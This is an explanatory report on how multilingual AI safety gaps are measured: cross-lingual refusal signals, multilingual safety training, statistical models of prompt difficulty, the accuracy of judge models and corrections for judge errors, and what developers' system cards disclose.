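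Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured whether harmful prompts in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi produce the English refusal signal at all. Their dataset, LoDNA, contains both corrected translations and versions that native speakers rewrote to fit local culture. For each language, they calculated how much of the English signal remained:

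retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100

Each r is the average difference between a model's numbers for harmful and harmless prompts in that language, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Real lists have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If r is (4, 0) in English and (0.2, 3) in Hausa, the retained share is 0.8 / 16, or 5%. The model in this example separates harmful from harmless Hausa prompts quite well, but almost entirely in a direction unrelated to English refusals.

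For the translated prompts, the retained shares were:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

A negative share means that harmful prompts moved the model slightly away from refusal compared with harmless ones. Rewriting the prompts to fit local culture changed the shares by at most about 3 percentage points, so unfamiliar local references can't explain the weak signal. Llama's 27% in Swahili is still weak, but it is the only share above 10%, and native speakers also found Llama's refusals better in Swahili than in the other three languages.

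The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues changed the refusal signal and watched what the models did, while Oppong and colleagues measured how much of the signal the prompts produced on their own. The same signal can cause refusals in every language even if harmful prompts in some languages fail to trigger it. The studies also cover different languages. Wang and colleagues' claim applies to languages in which models already refuse fairly reliably, and they warn that it may not extend to languages with extremely little data. Yoruba, the exception in their study, resembles the African languages in LoDNA.

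Wang and colleagues found the directions roughly parallel across languages, whereas in LoDNA most were close to perpendicular to the English one. Part of this difference may come from distorted measurements, because software often splits Amharic words into many fragments and the models' Twi was often incoherent. Oppong and colleagues also tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Strengthening the English signal in Hausa and counting the refusals would test more directly whether the mechanism works there.

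### What multilingual safety training changes

If models behave unsafely because their refusals are tied to English, training them to act in other languages as they do in English should help. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without writing example answers. The method uses two copies of the same model. The "teacher" receives a harmful request in a language such as Bengali, along with the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The "student" receives only the Bengali request and is trained to bring its answers closer to the teacher's.

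The training prompts were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The table shows failure rates for Llama-3-8B on MultiJail before and after one version of the training. A failure here is an answer that is unsafe or invalid, such as gibberish.

| Language | In the training prompts? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | 11.4% | 1.3% |
| Bengali | Yes | 14.0% | 2.2% |
| Italian | No | 22.5% | 1.3% |
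| Korean | No | 17.5% | 1.3% |
| Javanese | No | 39.4% | 5.1% |
| Swahili | No | 69.5% | 4.1% |

This is better evidence about causes than a correlation, because the researchers changed the training and the failures fell, even in languages they hadn't trained on. The model could already behave much more safely in Swahili than it did. The results also suggest a developer doesn't need safety data in every language, although a language much further from the training data than Swahili might not benefit.

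The training left Llama's score on a multilingual exam at 48%. Ordinary training on safe example answers also reduced the average failure rate, from 21.2% to 8.5%, but it lowered the exam score to 18%. Neither the exam nor MultiJail measures over-refusal, so a developer would have to test that separately.

Qwen3-8B improved much less in Swahili, where its failure rate fell from 94.9% to 63.8% under another version of the training. Invalid answers accounted for 57.1 points of the remaining 63.8, and unsafe outputs for only 6.7. Safety training had few unsafe outputs left to remove, and most of the remaining failures occurred because the model often couldn't write usable Swahili.

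### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

A model's unsafe-output rate in a given language can reflect several causes. The model may be unsafe in general, it may be especially weak in that language, or a particular prompt may lead to unsafe output only when translated. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes with item response theory, which exam boards use to distinguish a student's ability from a question's difficulty. They treated models as the students and safe responses as correct answers.

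They put MultiJail's requests, in 10 languages, to 61 model configurations, ten times each. This produced 1.9 million answers, which GPT-5.2 graded. The configurations were 16 GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, most of them run at four levels of randomness. Their formula for the probability of a safe answer is:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers give higher probabilities. The table explains the other symbols, with invented values for one prompt and one model:

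| Symbol | Meaning | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| δ | How much safer (+) or less safe (−) this model is in this language | 0 | −0.2 |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| γ | Extra difficulty of the language for all models | 0 | 0.1 |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | 0 | 0.3 |
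| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer from less safe models | 2 | 2 |

English is the reference language, so its δ, γ and τ are zero. The chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2 × [1.0 − 0.2]) = σ(1.6), or 83%. In Swahili it is σ(2 × [0.8 − 0.6]) = σ(0.4), or 60%. The chance of an unsafe answer is therefore 17% in English and 40% in Swahili. If τ came entirely from a bad translation, fixing the translation would raise the chance of a safe answer in Swahili to σ(1.0), or 73%, and lower the chance of an unsafe one to 27%. The remaining 10-point gap with English would come from the model and the language.

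The data alone can't always separate γ from τ. If every prompt is harder in Swahili, the difference could be due to the language (γ) or to each prompt separately (τ). The researchers therefore used 40 prompts whose difficulty varied little between languages as a common baseline, and built the statistical model on the assumption that most values of τ are close to zero. The baseline is imperfect. When they used a different reference language, the list of the 100 prompts with the highest τ changed considerably, although the results for English barely did.

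English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all four for DeepSeek, and two of the five for Claude. Configurations of the same model are hardly independent, but counting each model once gives a similar share, 6 of 16. Grok's unsafe-output rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, so its gaps between languages were much smaller in absolute terms. GPT models often showed the more familiar pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

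Poor comprehension could have made Grok look safer in Bengali than it was, so Zhang and colleagues used another model to find answers that showed Grok hadn't understood the prompt. Only 2.2% did, and removing them changed Grok's unsafe-output rates by less than one percentage point. The researchers also read 300 pairs of answers from models that were least safe in English. The English answers gave detailed help, while those in low-resource languages were short refusals.

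Another possible explanation is that MultiJail's requests work best in English because people wrote them in English. But English was also the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, which came mostly from a Chinese benchmark. Developers may have trained their models to balance helpfulness and safety differently, but nobody has tested this.

The correlation between translation quality and τ was about −0.10, so translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Bad translations still produced some of the most extreme cases. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car was mistranslated as a question about warming one up, and its τ was 8.2, compared with 0.3 in the example above. Correcting such errors would fix a few prompts, but most of the differences between languages would remain.

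Culture may explain a little more of the difference between languages. Native speakers examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found that 12 relied on ideas foreign to speakers of the language or sounded less threatening in it. The prompts with the highest τ were also more often about theft or weapons than about discrimination.

### Why the two gaps can move in opposite directions

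Poor comprehension can prevent harmful answers, as in the earlier isiZulu example, but it also tends to raise the factual error rate. The table shows both effects with invented numbers for a low-resource language before and after an update that improves only comprehension:

| | English | Low-resource language, before | Low-resource language, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts the model understands | 100% | 50% | 90% |
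| Harmful answers, % of harmful requests understood | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| **Unsafe-output rate** | **6%** | **5%** | **9%** |
| Correct answers, % of factual questions understood | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| **Factual questions without a correct answer** | **10%** | **60%** | **28%** |

Before the update, the model looks slightly safer than in English but answers most factual questions badly. After the update, it is far more useful but almost twice as likely to give a harmful answer. The bad factual answers (60% before the update and 28% after) aren't necessarily all hallucinations, because the model may have admitted that it didn't know or written gibberish instead of guessing fluently.

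Qwen3-8B in Swahili probably resembles the "before" column, with few unsafe answers and many invalid ones. Grok in Bengali doesn't fit this pattern, because it understood nearly all the requests and refused more of them than it did in English.

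## How much of a measured gap is produced by the measurement itself?

Measurement errors can create a gap between two languages where none exists, or hide a real one. If 4% of answers are unsafe in both languages, using a judge model that is less accurate in the second might give measured rates of 4.8% in the first and 10.7% in the second. Nobody knows how much of the published gaps comes from such errors, because few studies measure their judge's accuracy in each language. Researchers who checked have sometimes found large errors, even in Japanese.

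### The joint test by government institutes

The most thorough check is the ten-language test in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, which government institutes published in January 2026. Singapore led the work, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, both since superseded, and didn't say which results belong to which model.

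The full set had 699 prompts: 251 attempts to override a model's instructions ("jailbreaking"), 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. A third model labeled whether each answer was acceptable (safe and relevant) and whether it was a refusal. People who knew the language then reviewed the labels and replaced any they disagreed with.

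On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The share was slightly lower in most other languages than in English, but always within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Mandarin and Japanese were among the languages with lower shares, along with Kiswahili. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of the jailbreaking answers from at least one model were acceptable.

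English did worse than other languages on privacy. Its share of acceptable answers was about 8% below that of the highest-scoring other language for one model and 14% below for the other. Comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates the difference, since one of them will usually score well by luck. But French also beat English by 6 to 8 percentage points on a set of 36 prompts about private information, a difference of two or three answers.

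The prompts weren't the same in every language, so a language can look safer simply because its set left out the hardest category. The Cantonese and Farsi sets, for example, had no jailbreaking prompts.

### Where the judge and the people disagreed

The judge and the human annotators disagreed in 18.9% of Japanese cases, 15.0% of Telugu, 10.6% of Mandarin, 8.9% of Farsi, 8.3% of French and 6.7% of Korean. In the other four languages, including Kiswahili, they disagreed in 5% of cases or fewer. The judge's reliability therefore didn't simply follow the amount of text available in a language.

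The judge and the annotator disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user with a lock of a named person's hair asked about testing its DNA. The model explained what the test would require and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the annotator thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

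Other errors were specific to individual languages. In Farsi, refusals often begin with an explanation, and the judge missed refusals that did not come at the start of the answer. In Malay, it sometimes matched only an exact phrase and missed answers that expressed the same idea in other words.

The Japanese team published enough detail to calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the 400 prompts about privacy, intellectual property and crime:

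| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable answers, according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Judge's sensitivity | 51% | 37% |
| Judge's specificity | 100% | 100% |

Using the judge's labels alone would have cut the measured Japanese failure rate by half or more. If the same judge caught nearly every failure in English, this could have hidden a real gap between the two languages. The judge made similar errors in Farsi, where 21 answers were unacceptable although their English counterparts were acceptable. Most of the 21 were generally safe but included unsafe details that the judge missed.

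The perfect specificity may be inflated. The annotators could see the judge's labels, which may have made them less likely to overrule the judge. The Japanese team recommends hiding the labels in future tests.

The headline disagreement rates also seem to combine disagreements about whether an answer was acceptable with disagreements about whether it was a refusal. The French chapter reports 97% agreement on acceptability, which doesn't fit a disagreement rate of 8.3% unless the 8.3% also covers refusals. In the Japanese results above, the judge and the annotators disagreed about acceptability in 7% of cases, but about acceptability or refusal in 27%. The 18.9% figure therefore isn't an error rate for detecting unsafe answers.

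### How reliable are judges in other studies?

Many researchers don't check whether a judge model is accurate in each language they use it to evaluate. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used judge models. In 23, the researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a judge for five languages and checked it only in English. Eight papers had no check, and three of those covered low-resource languages.

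*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested how consistently five judge models labelled content across 25 languages. The average Fleiss' kappa was about 0.3, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it, but combining several judges helped.

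Judges may undercount or overcount failures. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) cites research that found more lenient ratings in lower-resource languages, which would hide failures. But in the joint test, the Kenyan annotators found that the judge had marked some safe Kiswahili answers as unsafe. An analyst therefore can't apply the same adjustment to every low-resource language.

A judge can agree with people on most answers and still mismeasure the unsafe-output rate. If 4% of answers are unsafe, a judge that labels every answer safe will agree with people 96% of the time. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* checked 600 of its judge's labels and found 92.5% agreement, but the judge wrongly counted answers as refusals more often than it missed refusals, so its errors would tend to make models look safer than they were.

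Having a second model judge the same answers can show how much a measured gap depends on the judge. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared answers that models wrote when told to use English with answers they wrote when told to use the language of a web page. Across 1,448 pairs, GPT-4o labelled 50.3% of the answers written under the English instruction harmful, and 57.4% of the others. GPT-5.5 labelled 48.7% and 54.1% of the same answers harmful, which narrowed the gap from 7.1 to 5.4 percentage points. Both judges come from OpenAI, so they could share the same mistakes.

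### How judge errors create a false gap

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers to harmful requests in each of two languages, and 4% are unsafe in both. The judge is less accurate in language B:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 400 | 400 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Unsafe answers flagged | 380 | 300 |
| Sound answers flagged | 96 | 768 |
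| **Reported unsafe-output rate** | **4.8%** | **10.7%** |

The judge misses more unsafe answers in language B, yet reports more than twice as many. Because 96% of the answers are safe, a false-alarm rate of 8% produces more false flags than there are unsafe answers. When unsafe answers are rare, a small drop in specificity affects the measured rate more than a large drop in sensitivity.

Measurement error can also hide a real gap. If a judge never flags a safe answer but catches every unsafe answer in English and only half in Japanese, true unsafe rates of 4% in English and 8% in Japanese will both appear as 4%.

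### Correcting for a judge's errors

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. Let p be the true failure rate, q the rate the judge reports, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge's flags consist of real failures it catches and sound answers it wrongly flags:

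q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms with p gives:

q = p × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With unrounded values of q, it recovers the true rate in both languages:

- Language A: (0.0476 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0376 / 0.94 = 4%
- Language B: (0.1068 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.0268 / 0.67 = 4%

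The correction needs a judge that does better than chance, so that Se + Sp is greater than 1. It can give a negative rate. In language B, the judge would flag 8% of answers even if none were unsafe, so a reported rate of 6% would become −3%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction in another field, set negative results to zero.

### The cost in uncertainty and human labels

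Analysts don't know a judge's true sensitivity and specificity. They must estimate both from answers that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an approximate variance, which in the notation used here is:

variance of p ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers the judge labels, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of unsafe and sound answers that people label to test the judge. The division at the end increases the variance more when the judge is weaker. It multiplies the variance by 1.1 in language A and by 2.2 in language B.

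The table compares two ways to spend 200 human labels per language when the true rate is 4%. The figures are approximate 95% margins of error in percentage points:

| Method | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels 1,000 answers, people label 100 unsafe and 100 sound ones to test it | ±2.4 | ±8.2 |
| People label 200 random answers, with no judge | ±2.7 | ±2.7 |

In language B, the correction gives the right rate on average, but a single estimate of 4% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0 to about 12%. Having the judge label more answers would barely help, because most of the uncertainty is about the judge's specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend a small pilot, followed by more human labels for whichever kind of answer contributes most to the uncertainty. Here, their formula gives about 165 sound and 35 unsafe answers for humans to label, which narrows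 the margin only to ±6.6 points.

When failures are rare and the judge is mediocre, it is better to have people label a random sample directly. By Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula, at a failure rate of 4%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 96.5% on both to beat direct human labeling, even if it can label unlimited answers. At a failure rate of 50%, about 85% would be enough.

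People would also have to read about 2,500 random answers to find 100 unsafe ones if 4% of answers were unsafe. A product with 20 languages would need 4,000 labels if each language needed 200.

ul Islam and colleagues spent $4,581 on human labels for hallucinations in five languages, or about $900 per language, compared with $77 per language for GPT-4's test passages and labels. They also struggled to keep annotators. Most of those who passed the screening test left because the work was so demanding, even though it paid $14 an hour.

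### Can a judge tested in English be used in other languages?

Testing the judge only in English would save most of this cost, but it could preserve the false gap. Correcting language B's reported 10.7% with the judge's sensitivity and specificity in language A gives 10.3%. Language A's corrected rate is 4%, so the correction slightly widens the gap.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this problem, though it compares two models in English rather than two languages. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers.

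Fiedler got better results with PPI++, which starts from the failure rate in a human-labelled sample and refines it using the judge's labels on a larger set. The method relies less on the judge's labels when they are less informative. With the same judge, PPI++ got the direction of the biology gap right but overestimated its size at about 15 points.

PPI++ needs a labelled sample that resembles the answers being measured. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the basic version of this method becomes biased if failures are more common in the labelled sample than in the test. PPI++ suits an analyst who has people label a random sample of the product's answers. An analyst who deliberately collects extra unsafe answers needs the Rogan-Gladen correction, which works for any failure rate as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

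### A correction that depends on how common errors are

In their study of 30 languages, ul Islam and colleagues used a different correction. They multiplied the share of tokens flagged (H/N) by the detector's precision (P) and divided by its recall (R), which gives (P × H) / (R × N). The result is exact if P and R describe the answers being measured, but they estimated both on other passages, in which GPT-4 had inserted errors.

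This matters because precision depends on how common errors are. Recall, or sensitivity, describes only how the detector handles real errors. Precision also depends on how many sound tokens there are to flag by mistake:

P = (Se × p) / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

Take a detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. If 30% of tokens are wrong, its precision is 0.24 / 0.275, or 0.87. If 5% are wrong, its precision is 0.04 / 0.0875, or 0.46. The table shows what happens when a researcher measures precision on text with 30% errors and uses it everywhere:

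| True hallucination rate, % of tokens | Tokens flagged | Actual precision | Estimate using a precision of 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27.5% | 0.87 | 30.0% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 0.64 | 13.6% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 0.46 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 0.14 | 6.3% |

A true rate of 5% is measured as 9.5%, and a sixfold difference between languages (5% and 30%) looks threefold. The Rogan-Gladen correction would recover every true rate in the table.

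Errors were probably much more common in ul Islam and colleagues' test passages than in ordinary answers. GPT-4 wrote passages of three to five sentences and then inserted six types of error. In the five languages with human labels, annotators marked an average of nearly four errors per passage. Such frequent errors would make the published rates too high. But natural errors may be harder to detect than inserted ones, which would make the rates too low, so the net effect is unclear.

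ul Islam and colleagues defend their estimates by pointing out that the formula depends only on the ratio of precision to recall. Even if both are inaccurate, the ratio may be about right. They also cite the correlation of 0.83 between rates corrected with GPT-4's labels and rates corrected with human ones, for three models in five languages.

This is some evidence that GPT-4's labels can replace human labels on these passages, at least in high-resource languages. It doesn't test the change in error frequency, since both sets of labels cover the same error-filled passages. The correlation is also partly built in, because both sets of estimates use the same flagged tokens, and within each language the labels change only a constant multiplier.

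That multiplier can still alter a comparison between languages. If the detector flagged 10% of tokens in every language, the published precision and recall would give these hallucination rates:

| Language | With GPT-4's labels | With human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Chinese | 12.1% | 13.1% |
| German | 10.4% | 7.9% |
| Russian | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| Turkish | 10.7% | 11.9% |

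The measured rates for German and Turkish are almost the same with GPT-4's labels but differ by 4 percentage points with human labels. The other 25 languages have no human labels.

The human labels weren't fully independent of GPT-4's either. Annotators had to reach 40% agreement with GPT-4 on ten samples before they could join. For the 50 passages that all five annotators in a language labelled, the researchers kept the labels of the person who agreed most with GPT-4.

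A better test would have people label a random sample of the models' actual answers in a few languages, including Hebrew and Sindhi, the two extremes. Until then, the small differences the study found aren't reliable enough to rank the languages.

### Problems a perfect judge wouldn't fix

Even if a judge labels every answer correctly, a comparison between languages can be misleading if translation changed the prompts. In the joint test, an English prompt asked how to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and sounds innocent. Another prompt asked the model to translate "Hello" from English into Spanish. The Malay version changed the word to "Helo", and the model refused because "Helo" isn't English.

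Some prompts no longer tested what they were meant to, even though they were translated correctly. The Cantonese annotator assessed answers by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* is out of copyright, so a request to copy it did not test whether the model would help with piracy.

The translation rules may have added to the difficulty. They required translators to leave personal names unchanged, which mixed Latin letters into Farsi prompts. The Farsi team also used formal language, although people may write to a chatbot informally. Some Telugu prompts had been translated from Japanese to English and then to Telugu, so any mistake in the first translation carried over into the second.

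Models didn't always answer in the language being tested. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so its "Telugu" safety rate mostly describes English answers. English also made up 62% of one model's answers to a set of Japanese prompts, half of one model's answers to Cantonese prompts, and 35% of one model's answers to Farsi prompts.

Counting unintelligible answers as acceptable also inflates the safety rate. The institutes added a "not applicable" label during the test, but the Telugu annotator still marked many answers harmless because they had nothing to do with the prompt. For example, a question about whether a man was someone's biological parent got a rambling reply, partly in English, about Reykjavik and the actress Reese Witherspoon.

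One way around this is to avoid free-form answers. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) measures which of several fixed answers a model assigns a higher probability. This separates the model's preferences from its ability to write the language, but it can't show what answers users would receive.

Finally, the institutes based their results on a single run per language, although models can answer the same prompt differently each time. Three trial runs in English and two in Japanese gave consistent enough results, but the institutes didn't repeat this check in most other languages. Most languages also had few annotators. In Korean, which had four, the annotators often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

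### What to check before believing a gap

1. **Did people test the judge in each language?** Look for its sensitivity and specificity, since overall agreement can hide one-sided errors. If the researchers corrected the rates, they should have used labels from the same language and from answers like those being measured.
2. **Could false alarms explain the gap?** When failures are rare, a 5-point difference in false-alarm rates produces a gap of nearly 5 points. Gaikwad's unsafe-output rates of 0% in English and 10.7% in Bengali, for example, could arise without a single unsafe answer if the judge wrongly flagged one Bengali answer in nine. Having Bengali speakers read the eight flagged answers would settle this, although it wouldn't reveal any unsafe answers the judge missed.
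3. **Does the gap survive a different judge?** A judge from another developer is a stronger test than a newer model from the same one.
4. **What happened to unintelligible answers and answers in the wrong language?** Recalculate the gap without them. If it changes a lot, it partly reflects how well the model understands and writes the language.
5. **Did speakers check the prompts, and did every language get the same ones?** Start with the prompts whose results differ most between languages, since translation errors are likely to be concentrated there.
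6. **How many answers make up the gap?** On one set of 48 prompts, the Japanese team found that 91.7% of a model's answers were acceptable in Japanese and 89.6% in English. The difference is one answer.

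## Can an English rate be used for a multilingual deployment?

An English rate usually can't be used for a multilingual deployment. A model's failure rate in another language can be close to its English rate, much higher or much lower, and the English results alone can't be used to predict which. The gaps reported in published studies vary too much between models to be much help. Developers' reports rarely give unsafe-output rates for each language, and they mostly test models without the filters of a finished product. An analyst who needs a rate for Bengali, for example, therefore has to measure it.

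There are four ways to avoid a new test: use the English rate unchanged, treat it as a minimum, multiply it by a published gap, or predict the new rate with a statistical model.

### Using the English rate unchanged or as a minimum

In Atil and colleagues' test, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 4.0% of requests in English and Llama-3.1-8B to 6.0%, so the two models looked about equally safe. In Bengali, GPT-4o's rate was 8.0% and Llama's was 54%. Using the English rate for Bengali would have underestimated harmful answers by 4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 48 for Llama.

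An English rate can also understate factual errors in another language. In the ISD's election study, 12% of English answers were outdated or false, compared with 18% of Spanish answers, so applying the English rate to Spanish would have undercounted the bad answers by a third.

A model's rate in another language can be lower than its rate in English, so the English rate can't be used as a minimum. English was the worst language for 22 of the 61 model configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested. Grok's unsafe-output rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. An analyst who assumed a minimum of 22% for Bengali might add a strict Bengali filter, which would block harmless questions, even though the bigger problem was in English.

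English doesn't always have the lowest rate of factual errors either. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 24.8% of exam questions about local facts wrongly in the original language and 36.7% wrongly when they were translated into English.

Even if the English rate is a correct minimum for other languages, it is of limited use. Suppose a company accepts an unsafe-output rate of up to 2%, and its product has a rate of 1% in English. If the company knows only that the rate in Hausa is at least 1%, it can't tell whether that rate is 1.5% or 50%. A minimum can show only that a rate is too high, and if the product has English-speaking users, an English rate above 2% would rule it out anyway.

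### Multiplying by a published gap

Llama-3.1-8B's rate in Bengali was nine times its English rate, or 48 percentage points higher. The table applies that gap to the other five models in the same test and compares the predictions with the rates that Atil and colleagues measured:

| Model | English | Prediction for Bengali, ×9 | Prediction for Bengali, +48 points | Measured in Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
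| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 54% | 54% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 36% | 52% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0% | 18% | 50% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5% | 122% | 62% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5% | 104% | 60% | 44.5% |

Only one of the ten predictions is close, and two are above 100%, which is impossible. Multiplying the odds (the ratio of unsafe to safe answers) instead of the rate keeps every prediction below 100%, but it still gives 43% for GPT-4o. This is an easy test because all the models got the same translated requests and had the same judge. A gap measured in another study would usually be based on different prompts and a different judge.

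Hallucination gaps between languages also vary. In Thoresen and Smart's test, Icelandic answers contained hallucinations about 6 to 18 times as often as English answers, depending on the model.

The best-known gap between languages is also the least suitable for adjusting an English rate. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) still cites the 2023 jump in GPT-4's unsafe-output rate from under 1% in English to 79%, although the 79% combines four languages. That is roughly an 80-fold increase, and multiplying any English rate above 1.25% by 80 gives more than 100%.

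Borrowing a rate from a related language is risky too. The three-model test described earlier found low rates in Hindi but a very high one in Gujarati. If someone has tested the same model in Gujarati on suitable prompts, the analyst can use that rate instead.

### Predicting the rate with a statistical model

Zhang and colleagues used item response theory to separate the effects of the model, the language and the prompt. If a prompt that is difficult in English is also difficult in Bengali, the same approach might predict which Bengali prompts will draw unsafe answers.

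*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested how well such estimates carry over, although it used exam questions instead of harmful requests. The researchers collected more than 568,000 answers, from 102 models on maths problems in 11 languages and from 103 models on Global-MMLU questions in seven languages. For each question, they estimated how hard it was, how easily a model could guess the answer, and how sharply it separated strong models from weak ones.

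Difficulty carried over best between languages and sharpness worst. The mismatches came from individual questions, not from a uniform shift across a whole language, so one correction per language wouldn't remove them.

Knowing which prompts are hardest doesn't give a failure rate, though. Researchers often score predictions by AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe answer had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A high AUC doesn't show that the predicted unsafe-output rate is right, because halving every predicted risk would halve that rate but leave the AUC unchanged.

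Three terms in Zhang and colleagues' formula depend on the language, so they can't be estimated for a language with no test results. If the analyst sets them to zero, the prediction is the English rate. In the earlier worked example, that would give 17% for Swahili, when the true figure was 40%. Using averages from other languages instead amounts to applying a published gap.

Predictions are more useful for designing a new test. English results can identify difficult prompts, which are likely to expose failures sooner. However, the failure rate on these prompts will be higher than on ordinary ones, so the analyst shouldn't report it as the product's rate.

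### What developers publish

An analyst might hope that the developer has already done the testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports a test of single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. It combines the seven languages into one "harmless response rate", the share of requests for which the answer didn't help with the harm. Subtracting that rate from 100% gives a pooled unsafe-output rate:

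| Model | Through the API, no system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |

Other companies build products on Claude through the API. Anthropic's own chatbot, claude.ai, adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, to every conversation. This prompt includes safety instructions, and it made Fable 5.1's rate about eleven times lower. Fable 5.1 had the highest rate of the four models without the prompt and almost tied for the lowest with it.

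The 5.33% rate may overstate how unsafe the answers were, because Anthropic graded them strictly. Much of the difference from Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. Many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use but included practical details.

A pooled rate does set a ceiling for each language in the pool. If each of the seven languages supplied a seventh of the prompts, no language's rate could exceed seven times the pooled rate, because the other six rates can't be below zero. On claude.ai, the ceiling would be 3.3%, which is fairly reassuring. Without a system prompt, it would be 37%, and Hindi, for example, could have a rate of 19% if the other six languages each had a rate of 3%.

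The ceiling also depends on how many prompts were in each language, which the card doesn't list. If only 5% of the prompts were in Hindi, the Hindi ceiling on claude.ai would rise to 9.4%.

None of the seven languages is low-resource, so the test does not give an upper bound for Swahili or Yoruba. The card's Global-MMLU results do include low-resource languages. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% across 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Anthropic's documentation breaks down its models' exam scores by language, so a developer can look up how well a Claude model does on an exam in Yoruba, but not how often it helps with harmful requests in Hindi. The card also gives no results by language for its test of factual hallucinations, which covers 41 topics.

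OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests of the model on difficult conversations based on real use. Its discussion of these tests covers types of harm but gives no rates by language. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. An analyst can use the results to compare OpenAI's models, but not to estimate how often a product will fail.

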